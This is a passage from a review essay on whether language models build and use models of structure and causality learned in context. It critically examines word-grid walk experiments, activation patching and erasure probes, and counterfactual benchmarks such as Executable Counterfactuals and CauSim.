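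In *Belief or Circuitry*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish copying from inference by mixing walks on two structures in one prompt. The structures were the 4-by-4 grid, which has 24 connections, and a ring of 16 words, which has 16. The prompt alternated between 100-token stretches from each walk, in varying proportions. From this test and two kinds of activation edit, they conclude that Llama-3.1-8B both copies and infers the underlying structure, though the evidence for inference is weaker than it looks.

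Their first argument is that Llama needs more context to learn the grid than the ring. They attribute this to a bias against complicated structures, and they measure complexity by the number of bits needed to list a graph's connections, which is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. They think induction heads would treat both graphs alike.

But a simple counter of transitions can also learn the grid more slowly than the ring. Each connection allows a step in either direction, so there are 48 possible steps on the grid and 32 on the ring. After 96 words, a grid walk has taken each step about twice on average, and a ring walk about three times. A counter that treated a step as learned only after three occurrences would tend to learn the ring first, even with no preference for simple graphs. The number of possible steps is also proportional to the complexity measure (48 to 32 is the same ratio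 as 96 to 64), so comparing the two graphs can't distinguish a bias against complexity from ordinary counting.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that Llama learned the grid later when more of the prompt came from the ring. Copying can explain this, because such a prompt contains fewer steps on the grid to copy, though they say it can't. When the two graphs shared the same words, one of the fitted values was at the edge of the range they had allowed. They acknowledge that this may have distorted their estimate of the bias.

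Their second argument comes from the plots. With equal shares of grid and ring, both shapes were visible in the activations, in separate sets of directions. They argue that copying would produce a single blend. But a blend can contain two separate maps. Take seven words and two rings, one joining each word to the next and the other joining each word to the one two places further on. Start with orthonormal vectors and mix each word once with its neighbours from both rings:

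ẽ_i = e_i + ¼(e_{i−1} + e_{i+1} + e_{i−2} + e_{i+2})

The first two components then show the first ring in order and account for 61% of the variation, while the next two show the second ring in order and account for 31%. A single round of neighbour mixing puts two complete maps in separate directions, so the two maps found in Llama could arise without a more elaborate process.

The paper also reports a change in energy in the wrong direction. It uses a version of Dirichlet energy adjusted for how spread out the activations are, and treats a lower value as a sign that the network has absorbed more of the graph's structure. But the value rises from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with 1,400 tokens, just as the ring becomes clear in the plot. The paper presents the two changes as moving together and doesn't explain why the energy rises.

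The rise is not evidence that the structure grew. It may just be noise, since it is smaller than the ±0.076 reported for the longer context. The values from the short contexts could also be misleadingly low. A random walk on a ring of 16 words takes 120 steps on average to reach them all, so some averages would be based on very few visits, and words visited close together in the prompt might have similar activations for that reason alone. Unrelated vectors would score about 1.07, so both values still suggest some structure.

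### Moving activations between prompts

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tested more directly whether the network uses what it represents by editing its activations. They made 200 pairs of prompts, each with one grid walk and one ring walk ending on the same word. They ran the ring prompt but replaced the activations at its last word with those from the grid prompt, a method called patching. A score of 0 meant Llama still favoured the ring's neighbours as before, and 1 meant it favoured the grid's neighbours as strongly as it had on the grid prompt. The score was 0.60 when they patched layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

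By itself, this shows only that the prediction passes through the last word's activations. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer network, so those activations should largely contain the answer by then, regardless of how the network computed it.

To rule out copying, the researchers looked separately at "held-out" connections, which they defined as those missing from the ring prompt. Patching at layers 26 and 30 favoured these connections too, which they take as a sign of something beyond remembered steps. But the patched activations came from the grid prompt, where a walk of 1,400 tokens would have taken each possible step about 29 times. Llama could have copied the right neighbours while processing the grid prompt, and the patch would then have carried the result across. A fair test would use connections missing from both prompts.

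Their other edit, called steering, is harder to explain this way. They computed the average difference between activations on 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts, then added this one vector to the activations on 500 new ring prompts. At the greatest strength they tried, the vector scored 0.449 on the same scale, averaged over layers 20 to 28. A random vector of the same length scored 0.019, and a vector computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels scored −0.006. Reversing the real vector shifted predictions in the opposite direction.

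The controls show that this vector has a specific effect, but it could produce that effect either by raising the grid's neighbours or by lowering the ring's. If Llama's preferences are about equally strong on the two kinds of prompt, having no preference would score 0.5. An average of 0.449 could therefore mean that the vector mostly cancelled the preference for the ring without adding one for the grid. The effect was stronger in later layers, so the score may have exceeded 0.5 in some of them. But the vector was much less effective at raising particular held-out connections, where a map should be most useful.

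### Context as evidence

Kowalyshyn and colleagues took the form of their learning curve from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025). The "dual" in that title refers to two ways of changing a model's behaviour: adding examples to the prompt and adding a vector to the activations. Bigelow and colleagues did not test graphs or induction circuits, though Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe the study as evidence that Bayesian updating and induction circuits both contribute.

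Most of their prompts contained up to 128 questions with yes-or-no answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. They treat this as the model's belief in the persona, and model its log-odds as

a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting belief, N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the added vector, and a and γ set how much the vector and the examples count. The exponent makes each further example count for less. With b = −6, γ = 1 and α = ½, for instance, the model would need 36 examples to reach even odds. A vector that added 2 to the log-odds would reduce that to 16. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for vector strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. It also worked well when the prompt swapped the labels in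 a task about the sentiment of financial news.

This is strong evidence that examples and steering vectors add up in a predictable way, but it doesn't show how Llama learns a grid. A log-odds formula gives an S-shaped curve, but a copying circuit could also produce one if each repetition of a step raised the score it gives the next word. More importantly, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the concepts come from training and that the prompt only changes how much weight each one gets. That assumption fits a familiar character type such as a psychopath, but not a new arrangement of words on a grid.

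### A map of what follows what

Graph tracing clearly meets two of the five conditions: the arrangement is new, and Llama can only have learned it from the prompt. Ransome's experiment suggests that the model uses at least some of the information in the grid, though perhaps only to copy. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori et al., 2026) reports that models have difficulty with reuse, while Matsutani and colleagues report models that do use such layouts for a second task.

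Even a perfect map of the grid wouldn't meet the causal condition, because it records which words follow which but not what makes them do so. A program might choose each new word based on the current one, or it might replay a recorded walk. Both methods would produce the same kind of list and therefore the same map. If someone changed the current word to "milk", a program that chooses based on the current word would pick a neighbour of "milk" next. A recording would continue as before, so the next word could be anywhere on the grid.

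The map doesn't show whether earlier words determine later ones. A long random walk on a grid has the same statistics backwards as forwards, since the program steps from "apple" to "bird" as often as from "bird" to "apple". Kowalyshyn and colleagues used this symmetry to prepare prompts that ended on a particular word, by starting a walk at that word and reversing it.

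## Whether the structure held in activations is used for a new task

The grid in Llama's activations is part of a working model only if the network can use it for something other than continuing the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues call a representation "deployable" for a given prompt if the model uses it there, and "inert" otherwise. A representation is "flexibly deployable" if it also helps with prompts of a different kind from the one that produced it. Such a representation meets the conditions of use and reusability, two of the five required for the full claim.

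These conditions are harder to meet than readability. Neighbour mixing can produce a map of the grid as a by-product, even if no later layer uses it. To use the map, the network has to retrieve it at a later position in the text and combine it with the question.

The order of the layers also makes the structure harder to use. At each layer, a token's attention can read only what earlier tokens had computed by the layer below. If a map first appears at layer 26 of a 32-layer network, a later token can't read it before layer 27. That leaves six layers to find the starting word, apply a rule and produce an answer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the architecture, because a state becomes harder to use as it moves to deeper layers.

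### Readable but unused

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives a clear example of information that can be decoded from a model's activations but that the model doesn't use. The researchers trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. After "([{", for instance, the curly bracket has to close first. A probe could read how many brackets were open, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but erasing that information did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one point.

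Further edits showed that the directions encoding bracket depth and distance help determine where attention goes, so a representation that seems unused in one test can still affect the network in another way. The networks had only two layers, with one attention head per layer, but *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in a much larger model, Qwen3 14B. Directions that often reveal which broader category a concept belongs to only weakly control the words that model predicts.

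### A short delay

Lepori and colleagues first tested how a delay affects a model's use of a graph's layout. They studied the open models Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2, with 13 billion. The words lay on a grid or a line with 16 or 25 places. In one condition, the walk formed the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to name the next word in its reply, so several formatting tokens separated the walk from the prediction.

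The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first condition but struggled in the second, which had a delay. The map in their activations was about equally good in both conditions, and if anything slightly better in the second. Longer prompts did not help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the map is largely inert.

Copying explains this result well. After the delay, the current token is no longer a word from the walk, so an induction circuit can't match it to an earlier step. The network would first have to retrieve the walk's last word and then look up what followed it earlier. The good scores without a delay therefore probably came more from copying than from using the map.

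### Two steps down

In the main test, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, the model has to do more than name a neighbouring word. The prompt contains a walk across the grid, followed by pairs of words that illustrate a rule such as "two steps down". The model then has to apply the rule to a new word. If "wing" is two places below "city", the answer for "city" is "wing". The words are arbitrary, so the rule makes sense only in terms of their positions on the grid, and the walk never goes directly from "city" to "wing".

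The best grid scores for both one-step and two-step rules were about 40%, on the 4-by-4 grid. Shortcuts do nearly as well. For the one-step rule, a model could pick at random from the words it had seen next to the given one. Corner words have two neighbours, other edge words three and inner words four, so this guess is right 33% of the time over the 12 words that have another word below them.

For the two-step rule, the small grid has only eight pairs, and no word is in more than one of them. The six pairs in the prompt rule out 12 of the 16 words, and the new word can't be its own answer. A guess among the three remaining words is also right 33% of the time.

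Difficulty inferring the rule was not the main reason the models failed. When Lepori and colleagues listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored over 75% on the small grid. The activations also encoded the layout less strongly for the example pairs than for the walk, which suggests that the models weren't carrying it over to the part of the prompt where the task required it.

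The models might also have done badly because they hadn't connected the pairs with the walk. To test this, the researchers put three rounds in one prompt, each with a walk and three example pairs, and kept every word in the same place throughout, but the models still did badly.

### Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5

Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, all of which write reasoning text before answering. Some partly succeeded on lines, with one-step and two-step rules, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt explicitly described the layout, the two Gemini models scored at or near 100%.

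The models therefore had difficulty working out the layout or using it. When the researchers asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk, the models usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. The researchers marked these descriptions leniently, ignoring whether the models had put any words in the right place.

A model needs to use much less of the layout for a line than for a grid. A word on a line has at most two words exactly two steps away, one in each direction. The word in the middle of a 5-by-5 grid has eight, four along its row and column and four diagonal to it. A list of neighbours is still enough to distinguish the two kinds, because the middle word shares one neighbour with each word in its row or column that is two steps away, and two with each diagonal word. But a model has to keep track of many more connections to do this.

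Reasoning text didn't consistently help. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when the researchers limited its reasoning to 128 tokens, but Flash often did better with no reasoning. Telling the models the grid's size and that the rule concerned positions raised their scores, but they still made mistakes.

Newer models have replaced all four, and the collapse on grids no longer describes what the best ones can do.

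### Worked examples from other worlds

In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues adapted the task, placing names of fruit on five kinds of grid and using walks of only 48 to 80 words. Before the real question, the prompt contained up to 32 worked examples, each with its own walk, its own pairs illustrating "two steps to the right", and a correct answer. The fruit were in different places in every example, so the examples gave no information about the layout in the real question.

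The researchers excluded lines because a model could succeed on them by copying the word two places earlier in the sequence. They also excluded questions whose answer appeared in the walk exactly two places before or after the given word.

Worked examples raised accuracy in all nine models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-6.1 Terra. In three Qwen3 models, they helped even when they came from other kinds of grid than the one in the question. GPT-6.1 Terra exceeded 80% with 32 examples. The researchers had switched off its reasoning, told it to reply with a single word from a list and capped its reply at 16 tokens, so it had no room to work the answer out in text. (They ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at its "low" reasoning setting, so that model may have reasoned a little.)

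Part of the gain comes from elimination. Worked examples can teach a model that the answer is never a word from the pairs it has just seen, which again leaves three candidates on the 4-by-4 grid. To measure this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys the layout but still allows elimination. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well with the shuffled walk, so most of their gain doesn't depend on the layout. The closed models did clearly worse when the walk was shuffled.

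With worked examples, more than a third of the answers that fell among the three remaining candidates were right. The improvement was modest for the small Llama model and substantial for the closed models. Examples that left out the walks or the pairs helped much less.

Even a score of 80% requires only a list of neighbours, not a map with directions. Suppose a model eliminates 13 of the 16 words and picks, from the remaining three, one that is two steps from the given word in any direction, guessing if several qualify. Averaged over every possible question on the 4-by-4 grid, it would be right 80% of the time if it had seen all 24 connections, though a walk of 48 to 80 words will usually miss a few. Such a model would still be doing more than simple copying, because it would combine two connections from the walk to do something other than continue it.

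### The same map in different directions

Worked examples don't seem to improve the map itself. Matsutani and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations which words were neighbours, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 4-by-4 grid, probes at layer 20 of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B scored 0.78 without worked examples and 0.76 with 16.

The map did move to different directions in the activations, though. At the last layer, the directions that encoded the map without examples overlapped by only 19% with those that encoded it after 16 examples. The overlap between 16 and 32 examples was 88%, so the map had largely stopped moving by then. Matsutani and colleagues think the move makes the map easier for the rest of the network to read. That is plausible, but the longer prompt could have caused both the move and the higher accuracy. A direct test would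 be to move the map in the same way on a prompt without examples and see whether accuracy rises.

To test whether the model uses the map, the researchers erased the map's directions from the activations for the final walk. For comparison, they erased the same number of random directions by the same amount. The table shows their results for the 4-by-4 grid, converted into the typical fall in the probability of the right answer.

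| Model | Map erased, no examples | Random directions erased, no examples | Map erased, 16 examples | Random directions erased, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 10% | 3% | 4% |

With 16 worked examples, erasing the map became more damaging relative to erasing random directions in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues take this as causal evidence that worked examples make the models use the map more, though the models still use it only partially.

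However, most of the change comes from the random directions. With worked examples, erasing them did less damage in all 15 cases, while erasing the map did more damage in eight and less in seven. The examples mainly made the models more robust to edits to their activations, though this effect was smaller when the edit erased the map.

The best evidence for greater use comes from Qwen3-14B, where the damage from erasing the map rose on all five grids, though only slightly on the 4-by-4 one. After 20 rounds of erasure, a probe on layer 20 of Qwen3-4B still scored 0.68, so the erasure was incomplete and the figures may understate how much the models rely on the map.

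Two other measurements are consistent with greater use of the layout. With worked examples, the position just before the answer attended relatively more to the walk than to the pairs that illustrate the rule. The activations for the words in those pairs also came to reflect the layout more closely, whereas in the earlier study by Lepori and colleagues the layout had become weaker there.

### ARC-AGI, web pages and Othello

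Matsutani and colleagues report that worked examples also help on three more practical kinds of task. In ARC-AGI puzzles, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule that the model must apply to a new grid. The other two tasks are choosing the next action on a web page and naming a legal Othello move given a list of earlier moves. The worked examples came from other puzzles, websites or games.

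These gains are weaker evidence that a model uses a newly built structure. The models solved so few ARC-AGI puzzles outright that the researchers counted correct squares instead. Copying the input grid gets 51% of squares right on ARC-AGI-1 and 57% on ARC-AGI-2. In Othello, a random choice among the empty squares is legal 41% of the time. A model could improve on both tasks by learning from the examples what answers usually look like. Matsutani and colleagues used probes and erasures only on the fruit grids, so they can't rule this out.

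### Active just before the answer

A model can hold information in its activations without using it at one point in a prompt, yet use it at another. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models lists of questions and answers that illustrated a simple task, such as finding an antonym or naming a country's capital. After at least one complete example, a probe could identify the task from the activations at almost any formatting token, including the "Q" and "A" that were the same in every task.

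Li and colleagues then copied the activations from one of these tokens into a prompt that contained a question but no examples. The model could often perform the task when the activations came from the colon just before the answer, but almost never when they came from most other tokens. They therefore distinguish a lasting but inert sensitivity to the task from a "just-in-time" representation that drives the answer.

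For 12 of the 14 simple tasks, the just-in-time version became more effective with more examples in the prompt. The exceptions were two counting tasks. The models learned these from examples in the prompt, but copied activations restored less than half of that accuracy. When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the activations at the colon carried only the first one. Li and colleagues suggest that the network spreads more complicated tasks over several tokens and layers, so their edits at one token and one layer would miss them.

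The grid experiments have the same limitation. Lepori and colleagues measured the layout in the activations for the walk and the example pairs, and Matsutani and colleagues erased it from the activations for the walk. But at the last token, a network might assemble only the part of the layout it needs, as the language models that Tang and colleagues studied do with objects in a story. So even if a network doesn't use the map in the walk's activations, it may still use a representation of the layout elsewhere.

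However, the network has seen antonyms and capitals in training, so the activations at the colon may only select a skill it already has. By contrast, the network would have to store a new layout in full in those activations or look it up again from the walk.

### A missing ability or one that needs eliciting

The poor scores on grids could mean that language models can't apply a structure they have just picked up, or that they can but ordinary prompts don't bring out this ability.

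There is good evidence that small models lack this ability or have it only very weakly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests of networks with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of one of the second three without written reasoning. This takes two steps, finding the matching person and then finding that person's birth year.

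No network reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The largest network did slightly better than that, but most of its advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of other text. Moving two places on a grid also takes at least two look-ups, so networks of this size may be unable to do it in one run. Larger models might do better, according to the same study, and GPT-6.1 Terra's score suggests that they do.

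Transformers can learn this kind of skill if their training requires it. Todd et al. (2026), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on algebra problems whose symbols had no fixed meaning, so the networks had to work out from each prompt how the symbols combined. The networks reached near-perfect accuracy, even on algebraic systems they hadn't seen in training. They learned to copy answers, to recognise the symbol that leaves others unchanged, and to narrow down the possible answers by tracking which symbols belonged to the system. The last method resembles the elimination that helped the Qwen3 models, so elimination can be part of a general method as well as a shortcut used in place of one.

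Evidence that a model has an ability but does not express it is harder to interpret. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight open models questions in which the evidence contradicted common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In about 97% of cases or more, a probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

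Ding and Zhang found that pushing Qwen2.5-7B's activations along the direction that distinguished the answers barely changed its answers. Replacing the whole activation at the last token with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of the model's mistakes. But they made the replacement at the end of the 28-layer network, so it may just have supplied an answer already computed on the other prompt. The results show that a probe could read the right answer from the activations, but not that the model could have used what the probe found to reach that answer.

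*Emergent Structured Representations Support* (2026) reports a more positive result. After seeing a few demonstrations, models inferred concepts from descriptions. They formed a structured representation in their middle and late layers, and activation edits showed that it contributed to the answer. The prompt shaped this structure, but the models had presumably learned the concepts in training, so a new arrangement of words on a grid is a harder case.

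Matsutani and colleagues' experiment separates the two explanations better. Their worked examples contained no information about the final layout, and in the models they probed, the map could be read from activations equally well without the examples. The examples instead improved how the models used the final walk. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the results therefore favour the explanation that the model already has the ability but needs it elicited.

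The language model's weights didn't change, so they must already have contained a method for learning, within one prompt, how to use an unfamiliar layout. This is true even if the examples taught the model the ability instead of bringing it out. Having such a method is enough for the full claim, which allows a network to build a new model by an old method. For the smaller Qwen3 models, elimination explains so much of the gain that a weak ability remains the better explanation.

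The need for worked examples still matters in practice because someone who asks about the dax device won't normally include 32 other devices with solved problems. Without those examples, a model that needs them could represent the wiring correctly and still answer the question about the held wug from a stock pattern.

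## Questions about interventions and counterfactuals in invented systems

The word grids had a layout but no causal relations, so researchers couldn't ask what would happen if a word were held fixed. Other researchers put a causal system in the prompt, as a description or a record of its behaviour, and ask the model what would happen if part of it changed. The model can't operate the system, and the researchers look only at its answers. These tests can address the causal condition directly, as long as the model can't get the answers another way.

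### Familiar names

A model can often answer a causal question from the names of a system's parts. If a prompt says that altitude affects temperature, for instance, the model can recall that fact from its training text instead of using the prompt. Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* that most work on finding causes with language models relies on this kind of knowledge, which doesn't help when the names are meaningless.

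Familiarity can also make a model look less capable than it is. In altered-rule tasks, the prompt changes a rule that the model knows well. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, and a model that has seen many ordinary sums may answer 89 even when the prompt specifies base 9. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) made these tasks well known, but the models it tested are long out of date.

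*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested the same idea on newer but small models. One of its altered rules puts addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. When the problems changed familiar rules, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. The paper concludes that the models recite instead of reasoning. But a model has to both follow the new rule and suppress the old one, and a low score doesn't show which it failed to do. The same model might follow an equally new rule in an unfamiliar system, where it has no old rule to suppress.

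*The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best on open-ended "what if" questions but were still far from perfect. The questions cover familiar subjects, so memory can help or mislead a model on any of them.

### Random strings in place of names

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, measured the effect of names by asking more than 20 language models the same questions with and without meaningful ones. The 11 questions, all about two independent causes of one effect, came from an earlier experiment with 48 students. One version used ordinary names from economics, sociology and the weather, and the other used random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig".

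The prompts gave no probabilities, so the questions had no single right answer. Instead, Dettki and colleagues checked whether one small causal model could account for all of a language model's answers. In it, the probability of the effect is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are 1 for a cause that is present and 0 for one that is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance of the effect when both are absent. If both strengths are 0.8 and b is 0.1, one cause produces the effect 82% of the time and both together 96%.

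The same numbers can also be used to infer a cause from its effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time and the effect has occurred. The first cause is then 89% likely if the second is absent, but only 54% likely if the second is present, because the second cause already accounts for the effect. Psychologists call this "explaining away". The students' estimates fell by only about 10 percentage points when the second cause was present, while most language models' estimates fell by much more.

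The researchers then fitted the formula to ten of the questions and used it to predict the eleventh. In a related study, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), such predictions had an R² of 0.94 for people's answers and up to 0.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Replacing the names with random strings hardly changed how closely Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the stated causes, so at least one model from 2025 gave coherent answers without help from the names.

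If a network reused one model of the system for all 11 questions, its answers should fit together in this way. But the questions were all about what one could infer from seeing some of the parts, not what would happen if someone set a part. Two causes of one effect is also a textbook arrangement, so this is also a weak test of whether the network built a new model.

### A number the prompt leaves out

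*CausalARC* (2025) covers all three of Pearl's levels. Its puzzles resemble the coloured grids of ARC-AGI, but each comes from a fully specified causal model, and the prompt can include observational, interventional and counterfactual examples. A simple puzzle of this kind could be a row of three squares in which the second copies the first and the third copies the second. Ordinary examples would be all blue or all red. Forcing the middle square of a blue row to be red would give blue, red, red, and that one example would rule out the third square copying the first.

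Performance on *CausalARC* varied widely between models, and between tasks for the same model. One of its four settings trains the model further on a puzzle's examples before testing it. This changes the weights, so success in that setting doesn't show what the model can do through inference alone.

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, used short computer programs. One of their functions takes a number x and also uses a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8:

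- If x is above 15 and r is below 5, it returns x + r.
- If x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, it returns r × x.
- If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose the function returned 23 when x was 20, and the question is what it would have returned if x had been 10. Pearl's three steps give the answer:

1. Abduction: multiplying 20 by 5 or more gives at least 100, so the function must have added. The hidden number was 3.
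2. Action: set x to 10 and keep r at 3.
3. Prediction: the function returns 3 − 10 = −7.

In the interventional version, the prompt states that r is 3, so the model only has to run the function again. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many tests described as counterfactual, including the altered-rule tasks, don't require abduction because they have no hidden values to infer.

Sometimes several values of the hidden number r fit the observed result. If the function returned only the remainder after division by 5, and 20 gave a remainder of 0, then r could be 5, 6, 7 or 8. If x had been 16, the function would have returned 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the model would have to list all four. The table shows how often three models gave exactly the right set of answers to counterfactual questions.

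| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Loops | Three hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 33% | 4% | 42% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61% | 59% | 47% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 90% | 74% | 42% |

Vashishtha and colleagues report that accuracy drops by 25% to 40% from interventional to counterfactual questions. They describe o4-mini as nearly perfect on the interventional questions but right less than half the time on the counterfactual ones. The table supports the claim about counterfactual questions only for functions with three hidden numbers.

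The scoring also explains some of the drop. An interventional question has one answer, but a counterfactual question can have several, and a model that misses any of them gets no credit. With partial credit, o4-mini's score on simple branches rises from 76% to 91%.

### Ten parts with nonsense names

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, February 2025) found that most models did little better than guessing on 1,200 counterfactual questions about systems whose parts had nonsense names. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) tested newer models on systems with one to ten parts, written as code. One set had invented four-letter names and the other had medical terms. The table gives the share of questions each model got right.

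| Model | Invented names, intervention | Invented names, counterfactual | Medical names, intervention | Medical names, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 14% | 19% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after extra training | 35% | 43% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 23% | 40% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 44% | 61% | 60% |

GPT-5.5 did about equally well on interventions and counterfactuals in the tests by Astorga and colleagues, who accepted any answer consistent with the evidence and didn't require the full list. This difference in scoring may explain the apparent conflict with the results of Vashishtha and colleagues. So counterfactual questions need not be much harder for a language model when it only has to find one possible answer.

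GPT-5.5 had to give the value of every part of the system, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. This could make its scores look low for questions that a short program can answer, even if it got most parts right. If its mistakes were independent, getting each part right about 85% of the time would give a score of 45%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5.

The gap between invented and medical names may arise because the medical rules are easier to follow, rather than because of memory. The two sets contain different systems with different kinds of rules. Many of the nonsense rules turn one arbitrary string into another, such as "XQ" or "xq", while a medical rule might turn a high exposure into an infection. Dettki and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about names because only the names changed.

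### Training on a method or on a world

The extra training in *CauSim* used only systems with invented names, yet it also improved the small model's answers about medical systems. Every test system was new to the model and appeared in full in the prompt. The training therefore improved a general method, which the model applied to each new system during inference.

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, a benchmark from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests language models on an invented world that they have learned through training. The researchers generate a world with known causal links and yes-or-no rules, write descriptions of how it behaves, and train models on those descriptions. They then ask the models for simple predictions, associations and the effects of interventions. They chose this design because it resembles how language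 models normally acquire knowledge.

The models learned individual mechanisms but had trouble combining them into new chains or applying them to new kinds of scenario. This is evidence that training on descriptions of a world doesn't reliably produce a causal model of it. The result may not hold when the description is in the prompt, because attention can look up each causal link there, whereas links stored in the weights may be hard to retrieve in unfamiliar combinations.

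### Two strings of symbols

Prasad and colleagues gave models only a system's behaviour, without code or a description showing which part affects which. In their synthetic data, a randomly built machine writes a string of symbols, and a second random machine reads that string and writes another. The task is to work out which string caused the other. When asked directly, Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters were right 49% to 52% of the time, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

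They then used the 3-billion-parameter model in another way. Without asking it anything, they measured how well it predicted each string, X and Y, alone and after the other. They compared

−log P(X) − log P(Y | X)

with

−log P(Y) − log P(X | Y)

and chose the direction with the smaller total. This was right 92% of the time.

The result is surprising because a perfect predictor that learned nothing from the order of the strings would give equal totals, since both would measure the probability of seeing that pair. The totals differ because Llama predicts imperfectly, and it presumably finds it easier to learn the rule that produced Y from X than to run that rule backwards.

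Even meaningless letters affected the predictions. With the original symbols, the method was right between 49% and 62% of the time, depending on string length. It reached 92% only after the researchers replaced the symbols at random 1,111 times and averaged the results. A language model assigns higher probability to some letter sequences than to others, so a test with invented names isn't entirely free of contamination either.

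Llama's predictions thus contain a clue to the causal direction, but Llama doesn't use that clue when asked about the direction. The causal reasoning comes from the researchers' rule for comparing the totals. The rule assumes that one string causes the other, so it would have to choose one of the two lamps as the cause even if a hidden current drove both. By the hierarchy theorem, inferring causes from observation alone always requires some assumption of this sort. On records from real computer systems, the method was right 61% to 78% of the time.

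### Pulleys that lift nothing

Models can also give a wrong explanation for a right answer. Cole Robertson and Philip Wolff, psychologists at Emory University, showed language models the drawing code for pulley systems, which lists where each rope, pulley and weight goes. The models had to work out each system's mechanical advantage, which is how much it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. There were five possible values, and four models were right 23% to 26% of the time. Their estimates depended mainly on the number of pulleys.

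In a further experiment, the models compared each working system with a jumble of the same parts and chose which had the greater mechanical advantage. The prompt didn't mention that one of them couldn't work. *LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025), a conference abstract, reports that the models chose the working system 84% of the time. The full paper, *LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025), also includes GPT-4o, which scored 71% and brought the average down to 81%.

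In their explanations, the networks missed the difference between the systems. In a typical case, GPT-4 chose correctly but wrote that the working system had more pulleys and a longer path for the rope. Both systems had three pulleys, and rope length makes no difference in an ideal system. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the networks represented the systems internally but that these representations were disconnected from the networks' written reasoning.

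The gap shows that the explanations left out whatever the choices depended on, but not that the missing factor was a model of how the pulleys work. In the last experiment, the parts of the useless system were connected, but pulling the rope put no force on the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus chose correctly 51% of the time on average, no better than chance. Their choices in the earlier experiment had probably depended on the scattered parts in one of the drawings.

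The prompt may also have encouraged the faulty explanations. The task was to compare two mechanical advantages, assuming no friction or stretching, which implies that both systems work. A model could have represented the broken connection and still written its explanation as if both systems worked. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

### What right answers can establish

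A guess between "lights" and "stays dark" is right half the time, so one right answer about the dax device is weak evidence. Guessing would give twenty right answers in a row about randomly drawn devices only about once in a million tries, but shortcuts could still produce such a run if the questions are badly chosen. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) finds that tests of interventions remain scarce and that many causal tests use multiple-choice questions, which may allow superficial shortcuts.

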